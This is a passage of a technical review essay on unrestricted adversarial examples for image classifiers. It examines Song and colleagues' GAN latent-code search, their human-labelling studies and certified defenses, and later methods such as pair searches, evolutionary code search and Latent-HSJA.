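Suppose the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the weight $\lambda_1$ is 50, as in the paper's main MNIST attack. If every coordinate moves by 0.3, each exceeds the tolerance by 0.2, so the penalty is $50 \times 0.2 = 10$. $\mathcal{L}_0$ also equals 10 when the classifier gives the target class a probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045. So even if the move makes the classifier certain of the target class, it lowers the total loss only if the target class's starting probability was below 0.000045.

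The penalty is much weaker against a large move in a few coordinates, because it averages over all the coordinates. In a code of 128 numbers, moving a single coordinate by 3 adds only $50 \times 2.9/128$, or about 1.1, to the penalty, even though 3 is a long way for a normally distributed number. Raising the target probability from one third to nearly one is enough to offset this increase.

For an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do, Song and colleagues replace $\mathcal{L}_0$ with

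$$-\max_{y \ne y_s} \log f(y \mid g(z, y_s)).$$

The search raises the classifier's confidence in whichever wrong class currently scores highest. If the classifier gives an image of a seven 0.90 for "7", 0.06 for "1" and 0.03 for "9", the search first pushes towards "1", but switches to "9" if "9" starts to score higher.

### Running the search

The basic attack has four steps:

1. Draw $z^0$ from a normal distribution and set $z = z^0$.
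2. Compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $z$ and move $z$ a step against it, scaled by a learning rate $\alpha$. Do this $T$ times.
3. Generate the image and ask the target classifier for its class.
4. If the answer is the target class, return the image. Otherwise go back to step 1 with a new random start.

The program checks the classifier's answer only after all $T$ steps, so a code that crosses the boundary early keeps moving towards a more confident mistake, as far as the other terms allow. Zhao and colleagues' search instead looks for the nearest code that changes the answer. The loop has no limit on restarts and returns an image only if the classifier's answer differs from the generator's label.

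Song and colleagues attacked four kinds of classifier. One was an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained on pixel attacks to make it resist them. Two others, by Raghunathan and colleagues and by Kolter and Wong, were certified: for many images, a proof guarantees that no pixel change below a set size alters the answer. For SVHN and CelebA, Song and colleagues trained their own networks on pixel attacks. They used these settings for the basic attack:

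| Images and target classifier | Attack | $\lambda_1$ (hinge) | $\lambda_2$ (auxiliary classifier) | Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Learning rate $\alpha$ | Steps $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Madry | targeted | 50 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 500 |
| MNIST, Raghunathan | untargeted | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| MNIST, Kolter and Wong | untargeted | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| SVHN | targeted | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 200 |
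| CelebA, female to male | targeted | 100 | 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 200 |
| CelebA, male to female | targeted | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 200 |

The penalty begins at the tolerance, but the final code may still lie outside it. In the first row, the hinge moves each coordinate that is outside the tolerance back by $50/128$, or about 0.39, per step. This is almost four times the tolerance, so the coordinate can overshoot and end up outside it on the other side. In the second row, the same calculation gives 7.8, far beyond the usual range of a normally distributed number. The program probably scales the gradient in a way that the published pseudocode omits.

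Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* that each step takes a forward and a backward pass through both the generator and the classifier. In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) measured at least 2.5 minutes for 1,000 MNIST images, compared with 1.8 seconds for projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign step and keeps the result within the pixel limit. Still, a few hundred gradient steps per attempt take far less computation than the roughly 620,000 queries that Zhao and colleagues' basic procedure would need for one image. This saving requires white-box access. Without it, one can search the same kind of conditional generator with an evolutionary algorithm, as *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) does.

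Keeping the generator fixed makes the attack easier to defend against. A reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper suggested training the classifier on the generated adversarial images. Dunn and colleagues tried this, using Song and colleagues' search to make new images at each of 300 training steps, and found that it quickly protected the classifier. Once the classifier correctly labels the images this generator can make, the search can find few adversarial ones.

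### What the auxiliary classifier adds to the search

The weight $\lambda_2$ was 0 in every MNIST attack, so those searches did not use the auxiliary classifier, though it had helped train the generator. During the search, only the label given to the generator and the term that favored staying near the random starting point kept the digits in their intended class. People judged that between 85% and 89% of the resulting digits showed the intended class, so the search could work on MNIST without the auxiliary classifier.

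On SVHN and CelebA the weight was 100, which makes the term very strong. If the auxiliary classifier's confidence in the source class drops from 1 to 0.9, the loss rises by 10.5, slightly more than the penalty for moving every coordinate by 0.3 in the MNIST example. The search therefore looks for images that the auxiliary classifier confidently assigns to the source class but the target classifier assigns to another. Every attack on these two datasets used the term, so the results cannot show how much it helped. Dunn and colleagues consider it necessary for larger datasets, and note that this rules out generators such as BigGAN, a large ImageNet model that comes without an auxiliary classifier.

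The term is useful only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both label a thin seven as a 1, the term steers the search away from an image that the target classifier gets wrong. Song and colleagues hypothesize that the two are "relatively uncorrelated". Some indirect support comes from digits that Madry and colleagues' network misclassified but people still saw as the intended class. A different network without special training labelled 92.7% of them correctly, so most of the errors were specific to the attacked network. But this test used MNIST, where the search did not include the term, and the other network was not the auxiliary classifier. The auxiliary classifier is also more likely to label these images as the intended class, because the generator was trained to produce images that it labels that way.

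Nor can it tell whether an image looks real. Wang and colleagues make this point by citing the earlier work on fooling images .

### Adding pixel noise

In a second version of the attack, Song and colleagues let the search change the pixels as well as the code. They replace the generator's output with

$$g(z, y) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ has one number for each pixel value. Since $\tanh$ always lies between $-1$ and 1, no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$. The search adjusts $z$ and $\tau$ together, and scales the gradient for $\tau$ to length 1 before each step, which they found effective.

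They argue that small noise leaves both the image's quality and its class intact. This is plausible for SVHN and CelebA, where the limit was 0.03. But the limit on MNIST was 0.3, and in the same paper they describe digits from a pixel attack with a limit of 0.31 as "obviously altered". The noise can also be visible from the beginning, because $\tau$ starts as random normal numbers, which give an average change of more than half the limit.

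Adding noise raised the success rate on SVHN, lowered it on CelebA and hardly changed it on MNIST. It made the MNIST images more effective against most other classifiers. The network that had labelled 92.7% of the digits correctly without noise labelled 73.8% correctly with it.

Ordinary pixel attacks are a special case of this version. In this case, a lookup table replaces the AC-GAN, so the code $z$ is a number from 1 to the size of the test set for class $y$, and $g(z, y)$ is the test image with that number. The search starts at a random number in that range, with $\lambda_1$ infinitely large and $\lambda_2$ set to 0. The hinge prevents any move to another image, so only the noise can change, and the search becomes a pixel attack on a real test image, much like the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent. Song and colleagues suggest that their framework also covers Zhao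 and colleagues' search, given a suitable generative model.

### Why small moves in the code can change the answer

Song and colleagues explain their results by extending the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues from pixels to latent codes. Take a classifier with two classes, whose answer depends on whether a score $s$ is positive or negative. Suppose that the score of a generated image is roughly a weighted sum of the numbers in its code:

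$$s(g(z, y)) \approx w_g^{\top} z + b_g.$$

Moving each coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, $\delta_z = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_g)$, changes the score by

$$s(g(z^0 + \delta_z, y)) - s(g(z^0, y)) \approx \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_{g,i}| = \epsilon\, \bar{w}\, d,$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average size of a weight. Song and colleagues write the change as $\epsilon$ times the length of the code, leaving out $\bar{w}$. Reversing the signs lowers the score by the same amount.

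For example, if the code has 128 numbers and every weight has size 0.5, moving each number by 0.1 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 6.4. If the score is the log-odds of the right class, that can take a classifier from 96% confident of the right answer to 96% confident of the wrong one. Moves of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, changing the score by only about 0.57, so the classifier would typically stay more than 90% confident of the right answer. Zhao and colleagues' method has this weakness because it samples at random.

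The argument assumes an ideal generator, so that any change in the classifier's answer is a mistake. Song and colleagues argue separately that even with an imperfect generator, the classifier is more likely to be the source of the mistake. The argument also assumes that the score stays nearly linear in the code throughout the move. This may not hold even if the classifier is nearly linear in the pixels, because the generator that maps the code to pixels is nonlinear.

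A long code is not enough either, because the weights must not be tiny. With an ideal generator, moving the code changes only style, such as slant or pen thickness. A classifier that ignored style would have weights near zero, so moving the code would never change its answer. The linear argument shows that many small responses to style can add up, but this requires a classifier that responds to style.

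*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) reaches a more general result without assuming a linear score. If a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent code produces the data, then every classifier is vulnerable to very small changes. This includes human vision, so if people resist such changes, no generator of this kind can accurately model natural images. The result is also of limited use to an attacker, because a change that alters what people see does not produce an adversarial example.

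*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) addresses this problem by studying attacks that leave the true label unchanged. In one of its models, the true label depends on a weighted sum of the latent code, and the classifier is also linear. Whether such an attack exists depends on how the classifier's weights act on the latent code, which $w_g$ describes in Song and colleagues' argument. If $w_g$ points in the direction that determines the true label, and the classifier's boundary coincides with the true one, every move that changes the classifier's answer also changes the true class. An attack therefore needs a direction that affects the classifier's score more than it affects what the image shows.

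## Did people see the intended class in the auxiliary-classifier GAN's images?

People usually saw the intended class. When Song and colleagues had people label the images from their basic attack, the intended class won the vote for 84% to 91% of them, depending on the image collection and the classifier. The digit 1 was an exception, with the intended class winning for only about half of the images. The target classifier had already given every one of these images a label other than the intended one, so the votes determined which were adversarial examples and which showed something else.

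### How the workers labelled the images

Five Mechanical Turk workers labeled each image, and their majority vote counted as its true label. They saw ten images at a time and could answer "N/A" instead of naming a class. For MNIST, the vote did not match the intended class for 11% to 15% of the digits that the search produced. Careless workers explain few of these mismatches, because when Song and colleagues tested the same procedure on real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels.

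But a majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement. If 70% of people would read an image as a 7, at least three of five independent workers will choose 7 about 84% of the time, so the image will usually pass even though 30% of people would read it differently. All five workers chose the same label for only about half of the images, and for around 55% of CelebA's faces. If each worker had read images correctly 99% of the time, all five would have agreed on about 95% of them.

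The vote is also easier to pass with faces than with digits. The CelebA task has only two classes, so workers who guess will pick the intended class half the time. Five workers guessing among ten digits would give the intended one a majority less than 1% of the time. A score of 91% on faces is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on digits would be.

### What the "success rate" counts

The search returns an image only once the classifier's answer differs from the generator's label, so what the paper calls the success rate is

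$$\frac{\text{images in which the majority saw the intended class}}{\text{images that the search returned}}.$$

In one experiment, the search returned 1,000 images with the intended class 7, none of which the classifier labelled 7. The workers saw a 7 in 80.8% of them, which is the success rate for that digit. The other 19.2% include images of other digits, some of which the classifier may have labelled correctly, and images that people could not read.

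The success rate does not reflect how many attempts the search needed. It could be the same for a classifier that took a hundred restarts per image to fool as for one that was fooled on the first attempt, so it cannot be used to rank classifiers by how hard they are to fool.

Wang and colleagues later reran the search on MNIST and reported "attack success rates" between 43.6% and 87.8% across 16 classifiers. The earlier paper uses the same term, but Wang and colleagues used no human labels, so their rates measure only how often the classifier gave the wrong answer. Multiplying such a rate by the share of the fooling images in which people see the intended class would give the chance that one attempt produces a real adversarial example. If 80% of attempts fool a classifier and people see the intended class in 85% of those images, 68% of attempts produce a real adversarial example. Neither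 paper reports both numbers for the same classifier.

### Certified classifiers on MNIST

Two of the target classifiers had proven limits on their test error under small pixel changes. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained a network whose test error cannot exceed 35% when each pixel changes by at most 0.1. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) gives a much tighter bound of 5.82% for Kolter and Wong's network under the same pixel limit. That network's error on unaltered digits is 1.80%.

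Song and colleagues made 1,000 images per digit against each network, using the untargeted attack with no added pixel noise. People saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images made against Raghunathan and colleagues' network and in 88.8% of those made against Kolter and Wong's.

The digit 1 did far worse than the rest, at 48.3% and 57.3%. The next lowest was 7, at 80.8% and 81.4%, and the best was 8, at more than 96% against both networks. Leaving out the 1s, which account for about 38% of all the rejected images, would raise the averages to 90.8% and 92.3%. The 1s probably did worse because a 1 is a single stroke, with little to vary besides its slant, length and thickness. To change a classifier's prediction, the search may have to add a hook or a bar, which would also make people see something other than a 1.

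Song and colleagues print the certified bounds in the same table as their success rates, 35.0% beside 86.6% and 5.8% beside 88.8%, but the two measure different things. A bound of 5.8% means that a pixel attack, given a whole set of digits, can make the network wrong on at most 5.8% of them. The 88.8% is a share of only those images that the network already "got wrong". The generated digits also don't contradict the proofs, which cover only images within 0.1 per pixel of the digits they were computed for.

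### Classifiers trained on pixel attacks

The other target classifiers had no proofs, but they were trained on pixel attacks. The MNIST network comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry and colleagues, who trained it against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Song and colleagues ran a targeted search against it and made 100 images for each of the 90 pairs of intended digit and wrong answer, so the attack could steer the network from any digit to any other.

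| Images and classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Success of a pixel attack | Success of the search | Search with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Madry | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The pixel attacks in the middle column were untargeted, which is easier, but they could make only small changes. Song and colleagues say that the figures are not directly comparable and offer them as a sign of how robust each network is. By that standard, the SVHN network was not very robust, since a pixel attack fooled it on most images.

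The MNIST network is a much better test. Its 10.4% comes from Madry, Makelov and colleagues' *mnist challenge* (2017), a public contest to fool the network with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The attack behind this figure ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent from 50 random starts and left the network 89.62% accurate. By the time the contest closed to new entries in 2022, the best attack within the pixel limit had lowered accuracy only to 88.00%, whereas a search outside that limit found thousands of digits that people could read but the network misclassified.

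The effect of added noise is harder to interpret. On SVHN the share of accepted images rose by 7.4 points. Noise may help because the search can fool the classifier with it and leave the code, and so the shape of the digit, closer to the random start. But the noisy SVHN runs also used a learning rate five times as large and 300 steps instead of 200, so the noise may not deserve all the credit. The drop of 4.4 points on CelebA could be chance. At 100 images for each of two directions, there would be only about 200 faces per setting, and a gap of this size between two such samples is not unusual. (A rate of 91.1% is not possible with exactly 200 images, so the actual number was probably a little different.)

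### How good were the generator's ordinary images?

Song and colleagues don't report how often people see the intended class in images from the same generator before any search, and an 86% success rate is hard to interpret without that baseline. A baseline of 87% would mean that the search did almost no harm to the digits, whereas 99% would mean that it caused most of the failures.

Later work shows that GAN images can often fail to match the intended label even without an adversarial search. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020), a majority of five judges rejected about 53 of every 192 such images for this reason. That study used a different generator, so its figure cannot be applied to Song and colleagues' digits.

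Dunn and colleagues generated MNIST digits with a GAN that had not been tuned for attacks, and kept those that Kolter and Wong's network labelled as something other than the intended digit. People saw the intended digit in only 66% of them, compared with 88.8% for Song and colleagues' images, which targeted a network also by Kolter and Wong. This suggests that Song and colleagues' search does more than collect the generator's failures, although the two studies used different generators and different groups of workers.

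### Do the images fool other classifiers?

An attacker often has no access to the classifier's gradients, so Song and colleagues tested whether the digits they had made against Madry and colleagues' network also fooled five other networks. They used only the digits in which people had seen the intended class. One of the five networks had the same design as the attacked network but ordinary training, and two were ResNets, a common design for deep image classifiers. The table shows the percentage of digits that each network labelled correctly.

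| Classifier | Unaltered digits | Searched digits | Searched digits with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry's design, ordinary training | 99.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| ResNet, trained on pixel attacks | 99.4 | 93.7 | 84.9 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
| Kolter and Wong | 98.2 | 84.3 | 63.0 |

Most of the errors were specific to the attacked network. The first row suggests that its training caused them, since a network of the same design with ordinary training got 95.1% of the noise-free digits right. The two certified networks made the most mistakes on the noise-free digits, and Raghunathan and colleagues' network was also the least accurate to begin with.

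Raghunathan and colleagues' network was the only one that did no worse with pixel noise. The noise limit of 0.3 is three times the change the certificates cover, so the drop to 63.0% for Kolter and Wong's network does not violate its guarantee. We also learn little about latent codes from the noisy digits, because ordinarily trained networks are known to fail on pixel changes of this size.

These results also lend some support to the workers' votes. The three networks without certificates agreed with the majority on at least 92.7% of the noise-free digits. Such close agreement would be surprising if the workers had carelessly accepted badly drawn digits.

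### Can people pick out the synthetic image?

A digit can be readable and still look odd. In a separate test on MNIST, Song and colleagues paired each adversarial image with a random real one and asked workers which one was synthetic. If the two were indistinguishable, workers would be right half the time.

For comparison, they ran the same test on images from projected gradient descent, raising its limit on pixel changes until it fooled the certified networks about as often as their own method did. The limit reached 0.31 against Raghunathan and colleagues' network, where the success rate was 86.0%, and 0.2 against Kolter and Wong's, where it was 83.5%.

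| Attacked network | Workers right about the searched digits | Workers right about the pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 76.8% | 92.9% |
| Kolter and Wong | 78.2% | 87.6% |

Workers found the searched digits harder to detect than the pixel attacks, but could still often tell them from real ones. If a worker who doesn't spot the fake guesses, then spotting a share $s$ of the fakes gives a share $s + (1-s)/2$ of right answers. Under that assumption, 76.8% right answers means that workers spotted about 54% of the fakes, compared with about 86% for the pixel attack on the same network. Dunn and colleagues repeated the test with their own attack on Kolter and Wong's network and got nearly the same result. Their workers took the generated digit for the real one 24% of the time, compared with 21.8% for Song and colleagues.

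As in Zhao and colleagues' pilot study, the comparison makes the latent search look better than it is, because people can spot a strong pixel attack by its grey speckle alone. The result therefore reflects how clean the background is more than how natural the handwriting looks.

An ordinary generated digit would have been a useful third option here too. Without one, it is unclear whether workers noticed effects of the search or only flaws found in all the GAN's images. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) included this control for a later attack on pictures of scenes and objects. Workers took between 70.8% and 74.3% of the adversarial images for real, less than four points below the figure for unaltered images from the same generator, so most of what gave those images away was there before the attack.

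Fazlija and colleagues list Song and colleagues' work among the human studies of unrestricted attacks that offer no statistically significant insights. They write that such studies typically leave out one or more parts of a reproducible experiment, such as a sample-size calculation, attention checks, or details of who took part. They are concerned with whether people notice that an image has been modified, so their criticism applies mainly to this detection test and less to the class labels. Workers labeled 10,000 digits per certified network, so chance in which images were chosen would change the 86.6% average by well under one percentage point, and the trial on real digits was at least a rough check on the workers.

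### Which images the study left out, and which the GAN had seen

The paper has no experiment on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. Song and colleagues say they chose digits and gender because these tasks are "easier and less ambiguous" for workers than classifying images with more complicated labels, such as those in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

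The reason makes sense for a method that depends on human votes, because if people disagree about the class of an ordinary picture, their disagreement about a searched one is weak evidence about the search. But it also means that the results come from tasks that were easy for both the workers and the generator. Song and colleagues had a generator design available for CIFAR-10. They adapted the AC-GAN they used for MNIST and SVHN from one that Gulrajani and colleagues had built for CIFAR-10, and made it smaller for MNIST.

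The generator had another advantage because it trained on more images than the classifiers, including the test images. The difference was largest on SVHN, where the GAN trained on 630,420 images and the classifier on 73,257. This does not affect people's votes about what an image shows, but it may explain some of the classifiers' mistakes. In a related point, Song and colleagues conclude that both pixel attacks and their own succeed because of covariate shift, which occurs when a classifier is given images from a different distribution than its training images.

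### The published reviews

NeurIPS published three anonymous reviews of Song and colleagues' paper. Reviewer 1 thought they had done "a fairly good job" of evaluating a subjective question but was not persuaded that the images looked natural. Song and colleagues dismiss large pixel changes because people can see them, but the reviewer thought the generated digits also looked tampered with, or at least clearly distorted. The reviewer found the comparison with pixel attacks strange, since those images looked like MNIST digits with a fuzzy background. The reviewer thought CIFAR might have been more informative, because a richer background could hide such changes.

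The detection test supports the reviewer's point about distortion, since workers were right more than three-quarters of the time. Song and colleagues answer in the published paper that their images are still harder to detect than the alternative, and that they expect the gap to widen as generative models improve. They did not add CIFAR. Wang and colleagues, who were presenting a rival method, reran the search and also marked some of the resulting images as unrealistic, including clothes and details of faces.

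Reviewer 3 objected that the certified networks and those trained on pixel attacks were built to resist small pixel changes, so testing them on anything else is "not a fair evaluation", and wanted the paper to say this more explicitly. The published paper partly does so, stating that the certificates apply to pixel changes below a set size and that the pixel-attack figures are not directly comparable with its own, but it still describes the attack as defeating the defenses. This reflects a disagreement about what a defense is for. Song and colleagues argue that any input that fools a classifier without confusing people is a potential security threat, whether or not it started as a photograph. On that view, the experiments are useful because they show how little the guarantees cover, even though no guarantee failed.

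Reviewer 2's main concern was originality. The submission had not cited AdvGAN, which uses a GAN to produce small pixel changes, or DeepDGA, which uses one to invent internet domain names that a detector of malicious domains will miss. The published paper discusses both. It argues that AdvGAN's changes are small enough for its authors to assume that the label stays the same, whereas images made from scratch need human labels. It adds that domain names are arguably easier to generate than images. Reviewer 2 accepted the distinction from AdvGAN, doubted the one about domain names, and asked the authors to tone down their claim to be first. Reviewers 1 and 2 both raised their scores after reading the authors' response.

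Reviewer 3 also noted that all the datasets were small and simple. GANs had trouble producing larger and more complex images at the time, so it was unknown whether the method would work on a task such as ImageNet. Song and colleagues had not tested this, and their largest images were faces of 64 by 64 pixels.

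## What other ways are there to run the search?

Zhao and colleagues' ring search and Song and colleagues' gradient search each move one latent code until the classifier's answer changes. Later methods move two codes together, evolve populations of codes, or start from an image that already has the wrong label and work back towards a real photograph. Wang and colleagues retrained the generator instead of searching. These alternatives differ greatly in what they need from the classifier, but none of their papers reports votes from people on what the final images show.

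### Searching for a pair of images

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, looked for two codes $z$ and $z'$ whose images are nearly the same but get very different answers. If $f(x)$ stands for the classifier's full list of class confidences, the search solves

$$\max_{z,\,z'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(G(z)),\, f(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + \varepsilon,$$

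where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two lists differ. The search follows gradients, so it needs white-box access.

Searching for pairs of generated pictures requires neither a real image nor a label. If two pictures are so alike that people would put them in the same class, but the classifier puts them in different classes, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the search doesn't identify which one. Searching for pairs directly among pixel arrays would be pointless, since most pixel arrays are not pictures of anything.

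The distance limit comes from a defense that Jalal and colleagues wanted to defeat. The defense replaces each image with the closest image the generator can make, and classifies this copy. Suppose that an attacker changes a real image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ to get $x'$, and that $x$ and $x'$ each lie within $\eta$ of their copies, $G(z)$ and $G(z')$. The two copies are then at most $2\eta + \varepsilon$ apart, by the triangle inequality. Every attack on the defense therefore corresponds to some pair of codes within this limit, and the most damaging pair bounds the damage an attacker can do.

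Here $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's allowance, while $\eta$ depends on how good the generator is. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$ on MNIST, the limit is 2.5 if the generator comes within 0.5 of every real digit. If it comes only within 3, the limit is 7.5, enough to turn 56 black pixels white. Two images that far apart can easily be different digits, so a classifier that labels them differently may be right about both. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that a poor generator makes the attacker too powerful.

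They tried the pair search on a classifier that sorts CelebA faces into female and male, with a limit of 0.0002 on the average squared difference per pixel value between the two images in a pair. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the pairs met a looser limit of 0.0005, and the classifier gave different answers for 57% of those. The faces tended to have features of both classes, and the tiny differences within a pair were often meaningful, such as a trace of facial hair or wider eyes. So the search seems to find faces near the border between the classes, which people might also find hard to classify.

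Jalal and colleagues' best-known result comes from a variant that searches for only one code. They used it to attack Defense-GAN, a published version of the defense described above, whose accuracy on MNIST an earlier attack had lowered to 55%. They fixed one image of the pair to a real test digit, searched for a generated digit close to it, and lowered the accuracy to 3%. As they state the limit, the generated digit could be up to 4.0 from the real one. That distance is enough to turn 16 black pixels white, which could perhaps close the top of a 4, so some of these digits may have changed class.

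Jalal and colleagues also trained on these pairs, adding occasional batches of 50 to ordinary training on pixel attacks. They used a variational autoencoder (another kind of generative model) instead of a GAN. Accuracy on MNIST under a pixel attack limited to a straight-line distance of 1.5 rose from 89.9% to 96.3%. Too many pairs made the classifier worse, because it could start fitting quirks of the generator and end up guessing at random.

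### Breeding latent codes

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of codes, scores each one with a fitness function, and combines the better ones. It needs no gradients. Nesmachnow and Toutouh, in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, ran it as follows:

1. Draw 50 random codes for MNIST, or 100 for CIFAR-10.
2. Generate the images and compute each code's fitness.
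3. To choose a parent, pick three codes at random and take the fittest.
4. Cross two parents by swapping the numbers between two cut points, then add random noise to some of the numbers.
5. Keep the fittest of the old and new codes and return to step 2, for 400 generations.

Their immediate predecessors were Clare and Correia (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples through Latent Space Exploration of Generative Adversarial Networks*, who used a similar procedure on MNIST but left the target classifier out of the fitness function. Theirs was

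$$F(z) = 1 - |\mathcal{L}_D(G(z)) - 0.5|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the discriminator's loss on the image. The fitness is highest for images on which the discriminator is roughly undecided between real and fake. The classifier only sorted the results. An image became a candidate if the classifier gave it the wrong digit with a confidence above 0.5 and the discriminator's loss was within 0.01 of the target. A run produced 40,000 images, of which about 616 became candidates.

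On average, 82% of the candidates also fooled a second network and 83% a third, which had a defensive form of training. Clare and Correia count this as success, but it could equally be a sign that some images don't show the intended class. If a generator draws a 6 when asked for a 0, every good classifier will "fail" on it. Ordinarily trained networks got fewer than 8% of Song and colleagues' digits wrong after people had confirmed the class of each digit. Those digits were aimed at one particular network, so we should expect them to transfer less well, but the gap is very large.

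Clare and Correia acknowledge that their candidates included noise and wrong digits. They judged these to be rare because a map that places similar images close together showed no new clusters. But a 6 drawn in place of another digit would land among the real 6s, so the map would not reveal it.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh brought the classifier into the fitness function, which requires access to its confidences. They tried two versions. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the classifier's highest and second-highest confidences in the image $g(z, y)$, and let $f(y \mid g(z, y))$ be its confidence in the intended class. Then

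$$F_1(z) = 1 - p_1, \qquad F_2(z) = 1 - (p_1 - p_2) + 1 - f(y \mid g(z, y)).$$

$F_1$ rewards low confidence in every class. $F_2$ rewards a close race between the top two classes and low confidence in the intended one. The table works out both for an image that should show a 3:

| Classifier's answer | $F_1$ | $F_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 at 0.99, 9 at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 at 0.51, 9 at 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.47 |
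| 9 at 0.99, 5 at 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 9 at 0.50, 5 at 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Neither function particularly rewards confident mistakes. $F_1$ gives them the same low score as confident right answers, and $F_2$ scores them below a near tie that the classifier gets right. The easiest way to get a near tie between 3 and 9 from a good classifier may be to generate an image halfway between the two, which people would also find ambiguous.

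On MNIST, the classifier mislabelled 24% of the 1.5 million images generated with $F_1$ and 35% of those generated with $F_2$. These rates varied widely between digits. With $F_2$, the search found 108,399 mislabelled 3s but only 1,698 mislabelled 9s. On CIFAR-10, the classifier mislabelled 58% of the images generated with $F_1$ and 75% of those generated with $F_2$.

The confidences are less worrying than the formulas suggest, at least for $F_2$. In 95% of its mislabelled 3s, the wrong digit had a confidence above 0.5, and in 21% it was above 0.9. With $F_1$, a class reached 0.5 in only 27% of the mislabelled airplanes. But a classifier can be confident about an image that people find ambiguous, so these numbers can't replace human labels.

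The paper states that all of its millions of generated images were of high quality and that people could classify them correctly, but it reports no human study to support this. When Song and colleagues asked people to label their generated digits, the majority vote did not match the intended label for more than a tenth of them. There is no reason to expect a search that rewards confusion to do better.

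For comparison, Nesmachnow and Toutouh ran an iterated local search, which changes one code with random noise and restarts when it stops improving. Using $F_2$ and the same number of evaluations, it produced mislabelled images at rates of about 27% on MNIST and 55% on CIFAR-10. Evolution found 28% more on MNIST and 36% more on CIFAR-10, so a much simpler method achieves most of evolution's success rate. They give no rate for random codes without search, so it is unclear how much either method adds to the generator's own failures. They also cite a success rate of 25–30% for Clare and Correia on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although Clare and Correia used only MNIST and about 1.5% of their images were candidates.

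Counting every image the search produces is also a weak measure because populations tend to converge, so thousands of mislabelled images may be slight variations on a few codes. Nesmachnow and Toutouh list diversity among their requirements but do not measure it. Gibson and colleagues examined how well the results cover the adversarial region. With the same number of queries, two rival methods found more adversarial codes than theirs, but theirs found the most representative set.

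### Starting from the wrong answer

Many commercial services return only a label, or a label with one confidence. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, designed a search for this setting called Latent-HSJA. It adapts HopSkipJump, an attack on pixels, to the codes of StyleGAN2, a GAN that makes realistic faces. The attacker picks a source photograph, showing the person whom people should see, and a wrong label $y_t$. The search then solves

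$$\min_{w} \|w - w_{\text{src}}\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(w)) = y_t,$$

where $w_{\text{src}}$ is the code of the source photograph. A code has 18 layers of 512 numbers, or 9,216 in all. The steps are:

1. Take a second photograph that the classifier labels $y_t$, and use an encoder network to find the codes of both photographs.
2. Start from the second photograph's code, so that the generated face already has the label $y_t$.
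3. Move the code towards $w_{\text{src}}$, halving the interval each time, until it sits just on the $y_t$ side of the boundary.
4. Try small random shifts around this point. Averaging the ones that keep the label $y_t$ gives a rough direction away from the boundary. Take a step in that direction and go back to step 3.

Zhao and colleagues' ring search goes in the opposite direction, outward from the source. Na and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries per image, compared with the roughly 620,000 estimated earlier for the ring search. They quote a price of a tenth of a cent per query for the image-recognition service Clarifai, so one image would cost $20 instead of about $620.

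The success rate is 100% by construction, because the search never leaves the region where the label is wrong for the source person. That rate doesn't show whether the image is adversarial. The first image shows the second person, and the classifier labels it correctly. The image becomes an adversarial example only once people see the source person in it, and the procedure can't detect when that happens. Na and colleagues acknowledge that the result sometimes fails even when the two latent codes are close.

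Two automatic measures were used to judge the images. One is a similarity score from a face-recognition network, where higher is better. The other is LPIPS, a distance based on the features of an image-recognition network, where lower is better. Against a classifier of 307 celebrities, Latent-HSJA reached a similarity of 0.72 after 1,000 queries, compared with 0.57 for HopSkipJump on pixels. By 20,000 queries, the pixel attack had reached 0.90 and Latent-HSJA only 0.82. The latent search quickly changes large features such as the shape of the face, but then improves very slowly.

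Even these scores overstate the method's success, because they compare the result with the generator's copy of the source photograph, not the photograph itself, and so ignore whatever the encoder lost. In five trials against Clarifai's celebrity service, which covers more than 10,000 people, the average similarity was only 0.69.

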